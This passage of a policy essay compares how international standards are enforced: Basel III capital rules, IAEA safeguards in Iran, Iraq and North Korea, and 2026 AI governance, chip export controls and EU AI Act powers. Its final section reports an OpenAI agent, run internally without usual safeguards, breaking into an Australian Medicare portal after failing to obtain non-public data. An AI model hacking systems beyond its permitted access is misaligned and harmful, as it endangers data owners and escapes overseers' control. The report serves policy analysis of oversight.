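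The United States did not publish a proposal until July 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), it would have raised large banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent. Banks campaigned hard against it, and a softer plan in 2024 would have raised requirements for the very largest by 9 percent. In March 2026, under new leadership, the agencies instead proposed a reduction, which the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) puts at about 5 percent for the big Wall Street banks. These figures do not cover exactly the same banks, but each proposal was more lenient than the last.

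In the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the agencies said that parts of the framework "could be improved without reducing safety and soundness". They wanted requirements that tracked risk more closely, and one set of calculations for the largest banks instead of two. Wilkes (2026) reported in *Europe's next chore* that the plan also rejected the output floor, which left the EU with difficult decisions about its own. On 1 December 2026 the Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026).

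The EU applied most of the package in January 2025, but it kept the exemption for derivatives and gives some loans lower weights under the output floor until 2032. The European Commission's claim that the EU applied everything except the trading rules is therefore somewhat overstated. The Commission postponed the trading rules to 2026 and then to 2027, which used up its power to delay them.

In June 2026 the European Commission adopted a different form of relief, to run for three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) introduces an optional multiplier that cancels any increase in a bank's capital requirement for trading risk. If the requirement would rise from €100 million to €130 million, a multiplier of about 0.77 brings it back to €100 million. A bank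 whose requirement falls under the new rules keeps the reduction, so the reform can lower the total but can hardly raise it. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner responsible, said in the Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* that European banks "must be able to compete on equal terms with their international peers."

The relief may outlast the three years. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported in May that the Commission would start work on permanent changes to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones. The details were still unsettled in December, when the Commission seemed likely to drop a discount for banks that use the standard method (Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

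Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority first planned to apply the Basel rules from 2025 and moved the date several times. In January 2025 it chose January 2027, saying that it wanted more clarity about American plans and had considered competitiveness and growth. It has since delayed the rules on banks' own trading-risk models until 2028. The British rules stay fairly close to the Basel text, and the regulator expected them to raise the largest banks' capital requirements by less than 1 percent.

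### Why nobody punished the delays

States have tools to enforce bank capital standards against each other. In 2010 Congress allowed the Fed to consider whether a foreign bank's home country is making progress towards suitable regulation if the bank poses a risk to American financial stability. The Fed has not used this power to shut out European banks, and European governments have not tried to exclude American ones.

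Excluding American banks would harm whoever tried it. European companies depend on these banks to sell their shares and bonds, and the banks employ tens of thousands of people in London. Barring them would immediately hurt European borrowers and invite retaliation. The benefit would be a lower chance of an American banking crisis at some unknown date, which makes the free-rider problem unusually severe. FATF is also lenient with the United States, but it at least has a penalty that it regularly uses on smaller countries.

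Copying the other side's delay is much easier, and a government's own banks will usually ask for it. EU law requires the Commission to monitor how other countries apply the trading rules, and lets it postpone or soften the EU's version if those countries deviate significantly. But when the EU matches an American delay, American banks lose an advantage over European ones without facing a higher requirement than before, so they have little reason to ask Washington to hurry. A retaliatory tariff, by contrast, hurts the offending country's exporters and gives them a reason to press their government to comply.

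Each delay also made the next easier to defend. In 2024 the Commission cited the lack of American rules, and in 2025 it cited the lack of progress elsewhere. Britain cited American uncertainty, and by 2026 the Commission could cite British delays as well as American ones. Canada, which had applied the new rules early, froze its output floor at 67.5 percent in February 2025 instead of raising it to the agreed 72.5 percent.

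Delay also made the rules more expensive to follow. Under the trading rules, a bank needs evidence of enough real trades before it can model a risk, and it must hold more capital against risks it can't model. The Commission explained that few banks worldwide had started to use the new models, so outside companies had not developed data services that would have helped banks gather this evidence.

The American agencies gave mainly domestic reasons, so the delays were not just a matter of each government waiting for another. Other governments could still go ahead. Japan did so in 2024, although its large banks compete with American ones around the world. Switzerland applied the final rules in January 2025, less than two years after the collapse of Credit Suisse had shown it the damage a weak bank could do. Competition with the United States was a reason for the EU and Britain to delay, but it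 does not fully explain what they did.

### Capital rose anyway

Defenders of the Committee can point to much stronger banks. In its surveys of large international banks, average common equity, on the Basel III definition, rose from 5.7 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2009 to about 13 percent in recent years. The largest euro-area banks reported about 16 percent in 2025, despite the EU's poor grade. The credit rating agency Fitch observed in 2014 that European banks' capital had "strengthened notably" since the crisis (The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014)).

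Peer review was partly responsible. Switzerland and China, among others, corrected rules while the assessors were still working, because their regulators wanted better grades and could make the changes themselves. But the average had already reached about 8.5 percent by mid-2012, before the Committee published its first grades. Investors had become wary of weak banks, and stress tests by the Fed and European authorities were forcing some of these banks to raise money. The Basel III standard probably mattered more than the grading, because it gave supervisors everywhere a common target when they were already determined to act.

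Capital ratios can also make banks that use their own models look stronger than they are. A bank with $8 million of capital can raise its ratio from 10 to 12.5 percent without adding capital if its models cut its risk-weighted assets from $80 million to $64 million. The output floor was meant to limit this, so the countries that weaken it make their own banks' ratios harder to trust.

Even so, the retreat is small compared with the earlier rise. A 5 percent cut would lower a requirement of 11 percent of risk-weighted assets to about 10.5 percent, while the international minimum for common equity before the crisis was 2 percent. Governments that have just paid for a banking crisis need little outside pressure to demand more capital, but the Committee has no good way to hold them to it once memory of the crisis fades.

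## Nuclear safeguards: referral to the Security Council and the use of force

Nuclear safeguards are the IAEA's checks that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. A country that evades them breaks a treaty, whereas governments that weakened the Basel rules broke no law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires each member without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement, declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. These agreements are binding, unlike the INFCIRC/225 guidelines on guarding nuclear material. The inspections have made the IAEA a popular model for an international AI body, but the agency can do little to a state that breaks its agreement beyond withdrawing technical aid and suspending the state's privileges as a member.

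### From an inspector's finding to a penalty

Four groups have to act before a breach costs the violator much, and each can stop the process:

1. Inspectors must find the breach. They need access, and a state that refuses it can leave them unable to say what happened to the material.
2. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, must vote that the state is in non-compliance. The IAEA's Statute then requires the Board to report this to the UN Security Council, but sets no deadline.
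3. The Security Council must adopt sanctions. This takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.
4. Governments must carry out the sanctions. One that doesn't is in breach of the UN Charter but faces no automatic penalty.

Iran has been through the whole process once, and the second attempt stalled at the third and fourth steps.

### Iran from 2002 to 2018

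In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran, including a uranium enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work from them for many years. The Board declared Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

In July 2006, the Security Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions in December and widened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. The sanctions banned trade in nuclear and missile technology, restricted arms sales and froze the assets of people and companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. Russia and China voted for all of these measures after getting them softened.

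National sanctions did far more economic damage. From 2012 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they handled oil payments for Iran's central bank, and the EU stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the Council, Germany and the EU. It promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, stockpile no more than about 200 kg and accept much closer inspection. In return, the other parties lifted most nuclear sanctions. The sanctions had helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but they had not made it meet the Council's demands. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while under sanctions, and the agreement let it keep about 6,000.

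The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The Trump administration objected that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts, and some critics thought Iran could still cheat in secret, as Wasil and colleagues explain. The European parties wanted to keep trading with Iran, but their companies could not risk losing the American market. The French oil company Total, for example, gave up a large gas project.

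For about a year after the American withdrawal, IAEA inspectors continued to confirm that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran then began to exceed them, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent. A threat of sanctions gives a government a reason to comply only if complying prevents them. After the withdrawal, compliance did much less to protect Iran from sanctions.

Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 percent. In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235. In simplified terms, a plant reaches 60 percent by removing 988 of the other atoms, which leaves 12 in total, and it needs to remove only four more to reach 90 percent.

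### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

Inspectors had also found traces of uranium at places in Iran that the government had never declared as nuclear sites. For six years they asked where the material had come from and where it was now, but got no credible answer. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance over this. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give Iran time to cooperate.

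Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) notes that inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and no inspector has ever seen the plant.

The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Together the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

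### The sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

The 2015 agreement included a way around the veto, usually called snapback. Any party could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions would return. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but no member could use its veto to block their return.

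The United States had tried to use snapback in 2020, but most of the Council said that a country that had left the agreement could not invoke it. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in, triggered it in August 2025, before the sanctions relief was due to become permanent in October. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief won only four votes. A week later a proposal to extend it also failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Six earlier resolutions came back into force at the end of the month.

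Russia and China consider this illegal. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that Russia called the three European governments "chronic violators" at the first vote. Russia argues that they could not invoke an agreement they had broken, and that all the sanctions ended for good in October 2025, when the Council's resolution on the agreement was due to expire. The first argument has some force, since the Europeans had kept certain sanctions in place after 2023 that they were supposed to lift under the agreement. The second is weak, because under the terms of the resolution a snapback cancels the expiry date.

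Russia and China have not applied the sanctions, despite the stronger legal argument. The committee that should oversee the sanctions did not meet in the following year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The two countries also rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts that should investigate violations, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed the panel's renewal (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. But China has been buying about nine-tenths of Iran's exported oil, so Iran keeps its main customer as long as China ignores the sanctions.

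### What inspectors could verify

The IAEA's knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme was already incomplete before the bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places, and shut them out of the workshops that make centrifuges. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent at 440.9 kg on the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the remaining 8 kg was estimated from the plants' operating records.

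| | Just before the June 2025 strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | 9,874.9 kg in all, mostly verified | Size and location unknown |
| Declared enrichment plants | Access to three; a fourth just declared | No access to any |
| Number of centrifuges | Unknown since February 2021 | Unknown |
| Undeclared nuclear material | Could not rule it out | Could not rule it out |
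| Bushehr power plant | Inspected | Inspected |

The 60 percent stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the material is still at one site (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the material, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

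Iran still allowed some inspections after the first strikes. In September 2025 it agreed in Cairo on procedures for restoring inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites, according to IAEA (2025). They had not entered the bombed sites. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding a full account of its uranium.

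On 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. This war was much wider, and its first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so it would be wrong to treat all of it as enforcement of safeguards. It also ended the partial recovery of inspections. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

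### The second referral

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after its finding. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the sponsors said the Statute required the report and that the Board had repeatedly deferred it to give Iran a chance to change course. They admitted that the delays had brought no improvement.

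Iran's foreign ministry replied by denying any non-compliance and saying that the attacks had prevented inspectors from working. The attacks may explain why inspectors lacked access, but they don't explain the uranium traces, which were the basis of the original finding and had been the subject of inspectors' questions since 2019.

IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the referral imposed no new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" because of the likely vetoes (AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). The referral fulfilled the Board's overdue duty and recorded that most of its members still held Iran responsible after two rounds of bombing, but it gave Iran no new material reason to cooperate. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections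 resume at bombed nuclear* (2026) reports that on 19 November the four Western sponsors were again asking Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites.

North Korea is an older case in which referral had no result. In 1992 inspectors found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April 1993, but China opposed sanctions and the Council only urged the country to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze its reactor from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. The Board referred it again the next month, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea carried out its first nuclear test.

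The later sanctions were severe, and China and Russia voted for them. By then North Korea had a bomb, and it has since tested five more. Inspectors still have no access, and UN News (2025) reported that the agency, monitoring from a distance, saw signs of continued work at the main reactor and new construction. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The United States and ten allies set up their own monitoring team, and Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) raises a similar team as a possibility for Iran.

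### Osirak

Israel had used force against a safeguarded nuclear site long before 2025. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq, unlike Israel, was a party to the NPT. The Israeli government said that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make bombs, and that attacking it once it was running would have spread radiation over Baghdad.

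On 19 June, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. It said that Iraq was entitled to compensation and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to safeguards. The Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel neither paid nor opened the sites. The United States voted for the condemnation and briefly withheld some fighter aircraft from Israel.

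Whether the attack worked depends on what Iraq would have done without it. Defenders say that it removed Iraq's quickest route to plutonium, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States and its allies over Kuwait ten years later. They also doubt that safeguards would have caught a diversion. Roger Richter, an American inspector who resigned from the IAEA soon after the attack, expressed similar doubts to the US Senate.

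The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that the attack pushed Iraq into a serious weapons programme. Before 1981 Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without a firm decision or much money. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack Saddam Hussein backed a secret effort to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, although former colleagues dispute much of what he has said about the programme.

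The evidence from inside Iraq favours Braut-Hegghammer on Iraq's effort after 1981. The evidence on timing is weaker, because enrichment was slower and harder than the reactor route might have been, and nobody knows when Iraq would have decided to misuse the reactor. The attack may well have delayed the date by which Iraq could have built a bomb while making it more determined to build one.

Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to detect. Iraq did some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre that had housed the reactor, while inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings there and reported nothing wrong. The world learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the war in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might have had a bomb within a few years.

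Israel's next attack is better evidence that force can work. In September 2007 it destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. Syria cleared the site and allowed inspectors one visit. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, but the Council took no action. Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor, but it had relied on North Korean help and soon fell into civil war, so it was much less able to rebuild than Iraq had been or Iran is.

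### The argument over force

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against an ally that violates safeguards for as long as it chooses, and a country that gets a bomb in the meantime is very hard to disarm. Those who favour force argue that the states in most danger cannot be expected to wait. Force also avoids the free-rider problem, at least for a state such as Israel that believes its survival is at stake and will act alone even if the consequences are severe.

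The strikes on Iran did great physical damage. Early American estimates of how long they had delayed its nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

The legal case is much weaker. The UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence against an armed attack, which many lawyers take to include one that is about to happen. Israel argued that Iran was close to a bomb and that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, having exchanged strikes in 2024. The United States told the Council that it was helping Israel to defend itself. But American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building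 a nuclear weapon, and Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Bombing a country to prevent it from building a weapon it has not decided to build goes well beyond the usual meaning of self-defence.

IAEA member states have also adopted resolutions that describe any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of international law. Israel and the United States can argue that the Iranian sites were not peaceful, but the agency had not found that they were military. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak, but it could not do the same in 2025 because the United States would have vetoed the resolution.

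Collective action had also probably not failed by June 2025. The Board had made its finding only one day before the strikes and had not yet referred the matter to the Council. Snapback was still available, and no veto could stop it. Supporters of the strikes can fairly reply that sanctions without China's help would probably not have made Iran give up its uranium. That is a reason to expect collective action to fail, but it does not show that states had tried it.

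Damage to monitoring is the strongest practical objection to using force. Bombs can wreck a plant with thousands of centrifuges, but Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium fits in a small number of cylinders that a few trucks could move. A small plant, much easier to hide than Natanz, could finish the enrichment. By the standard formula, turning 42 kg of this material into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 54 separative work units, the usual measure of enrichment effort. One of Iran's advanced centrifuges does roughly five a year, so 174 of them, a typical group in an Iranian plant, would need about three weeks. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, which would take longer.

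Before the strikes, inspectors would probably have noticed within weeks if Iran had moved its uranium stock, giving other governments some time to react. Inspections have not provided that early warning since. Because the agency cannot find the uranium, nobody can show that the strikes prevented a bomb, though the failure to find it does not prove that Iran is making one.

American officials blame Iran for the lost access. Jennifer Locetta, a US envoy to the UN, pointed out that inspectors have worked throughout the war in Ukraine, and the IAEA insists that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Both are right that Iran is obliged to allow inspections. But Ukraine wants the inspectors, while Iran has reason to fear that the United States and Israel would use information about where its uranium is to choose bombing targets. Iran's deputy foreign minister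 said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

It is harder to tell whether the attacks have made Iran more likely to build a bomb. Its leaders can see that the United States has bombed Iran twice but has not attacked North Korea since that country tested a nuclear weapon. They can also see that Israeli intelligence found many of their secrets before, and that another attempt could bring another war. Grossi's report of no rebuilding is some evidence that these risks weigh more with them, but it covers only the sites the agency knows about. The agency still cannot locate the Isfahan enrichment plant, which Iran declared a day before the first bombs fell.

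## International AI bodies in 2026 and the pressure states already apply

The IAEA could at least measure uranium at Iran's declared plants and report a breach to the Security Council. No international body has comparable powers over AI. Several bodies write standards, test models or publish findings, but most of the pressure on developers comes from individual states, which usually enforce their own rules.

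### What the existing bodies may do

For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, the closest thing to a technical body is a network of government testing offices. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya but not China, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members run joint tests and compare methods so that results from Singapore and London, for example, are comparable. Their founding mission statement describes the network as a forum for technical cooperation and gives it no authority over members or companies. The institutes can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

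Budgets also limit what the American and British testing bodies can check. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the American testing centre's annual budget at $15 million and the British institute's at almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel and a discussion forum. The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity and review existing research on civilian AI. Under the resolution, their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they cannot tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together to discuss the findings, and its co-chairs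 write a summary, but it cannot adopt rules. The United States opposed this arrangement, and in February 2026 it lost a vote on appointing the panel's members by 117 to 2. The panel can still issue warnings, and on 21 September it said that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

In 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code asks developers, among other things, to test their models and share information about incidents. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Companies face no penalty if they never take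 part.

Two older bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write standards for almost every industry. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and correct faults. Private auditors, not ISO, certify companies against it. The standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model. A government or a large customer can make the standard compulsory by writing it into a law or a contract, as nuclear suppliers do with INFCIRC/225.

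The two leading AI powers have also built their own groups. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The American-led Pax Silica initiative works on AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, Britain and Australia. A standard from either group would at first leave out the other side's developers.

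### The Call for Control

Some governments want an international AI body that can do more than the existing ones. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed a joint statement initiated by Finland and Norway (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

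This would be more than any existing AI body can do, but the statement doesn't define the thresholds or mention penalties. The strongest power it proposes, convening states, resembles the IAEA's power to refer cases to the Security Council, except that there would be no equivalent of the Council to receive them. States would meet because a model had become too capable, and would then have to decide for themselves whether to act. The proposal for an International AI Organization is much more specific about that step.

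The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the non-signatories. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, so his absence does not necessarily mean he opposes one. The American and Chinese absences matter more, because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries.

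The signatories still have some leverage. The European Commission controls access to a market of about 450 million people, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. No signatory promised to use this leverage against a developer that refuses testing.

### European rules on models

The EU already has such powers under its own law. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require changes to it and have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent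 of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Independent experts drafted a code of practice in 2025 that explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it a year before the Commission could fine anyone. The prospect of fines probably influenced them, although they had already promised much of the same in their own safety policies. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission has had the power to fine for only four months, which is too short to judge whether it will change what developers do.

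A developer can also respond by withholding its models from the EU. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use them directly. If the leading developers did the same, European businesses would lose tools that their competitors have. European governments would face a more severe version of this problem if they excluded American banks. The potential loss gives the Commission a reason to negotiate before it orders a developer to withdraw a model.

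National regulators have acted against particular models under older laws. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so an Italian company could still download a model and run it on its own computers. The order enforced European privacy law and did not address whether the model was dangerous.

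South Korea got more from DeepSeek, which suspended downloads there in February 2025 after the regulator raised similar concerns and resumed them in April with revised privacy terms. In 2023, Italy restricted ChatGPT for about four weeks, until OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. These few cases suggest that such orders work when the company wants the market enough to negotiate.

### American chips and their conditions

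The United States can apply pressure earlier, because most of the chips used to train frontier models are American designs. Its 2022 controls on chip sales to China still let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to close that gap.

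Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Exporters must also get information about the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, officials will presume the exporter knew it needed a licence.

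The rule puts pressure on governments too. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need American licences, unless they are going to American companies that file reports, because the United States sees a high risk that chips sent there will reach unauthorised users. Singapore was included although it had signed the Call for Control two months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export law. The United States is enforcing its own rule unilaterally, and the rule concerns who gets the computing power, so a data centre in Malaysia could train an untested model for an American company without breaking it.

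It is too early to know how well the new rule works. The older restrictions made the best chips scarcer in China, but the Associated Press reported in September that Chinese models had made major advances and were gaining American users. The United States has also licensed some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 chips. In November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

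In the Gulf, the United States has offered chips in return for promises about security. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements.

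In July 2026 the United States then moved the United Arab Emirates to a more trusted group of countries, but it still required a licence for advanced chips unless the recipient was approved. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the approved recipients as Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies, and G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Approval for the two Emirati companies lasts 270 days, and Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) gives its expiry date as 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts. To remain approved, the two companies must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new decision based partly on their record of compliance.

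The time limit lets the United States keep its leverage after the first chips arrive, whereas a supplier loses leverage once it has delivered a single shipment of reactor fuel. But the Emirates' better terms reflected more than good security. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that American officials also cited the military partnership between the two countries, and that the Emirates had promised matching investment in American AI infrastructure. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, likewise lists the military partnership alongside the promise to prevent diversion. An equally careful country without American bases or money to invest might get worse terms. Unlike the conditions on nuclear exports, these conditions are not backed by an international standard like INFCIRC/225, so other suppliers have no common text to adopt.

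### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

When an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website, Australia had no chips to withhold and no law like the EU's. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running this one internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

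Documents that the government later gave to parliament show how slowly the news travelled:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after reviewing billions of past runs.
- On 10 September, it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email, staff noticed it during a daily check of the inbox.
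- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

The Australian government learned of the attack 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI recorded it. Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed the Call for Control on 21 September, about two days after his office found out. He publicly criticized OpenAI later that week (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

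The Australian government could demand little. It was still considering whether to make companies report AI-related cyber incidents, and it was reviewing whether the hack had broken Australian law. A prosecution would be difficult because Australian offences for unauthorised access generally require someone who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI had asked the agent for research on medical spending. Blocking ChatGPT would have punished the company but could not have prevented the attack, since the agent was an internal OpenAI system that reached the portal over the internet.

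Public embarrassment achieved more. Kwon flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and admitted that the company's response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI apologised and promised to notify victims even when it had only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the company was setting up a local taskforce, now monitored models in real time during tests, and would support mandatory disclosure of incidents.

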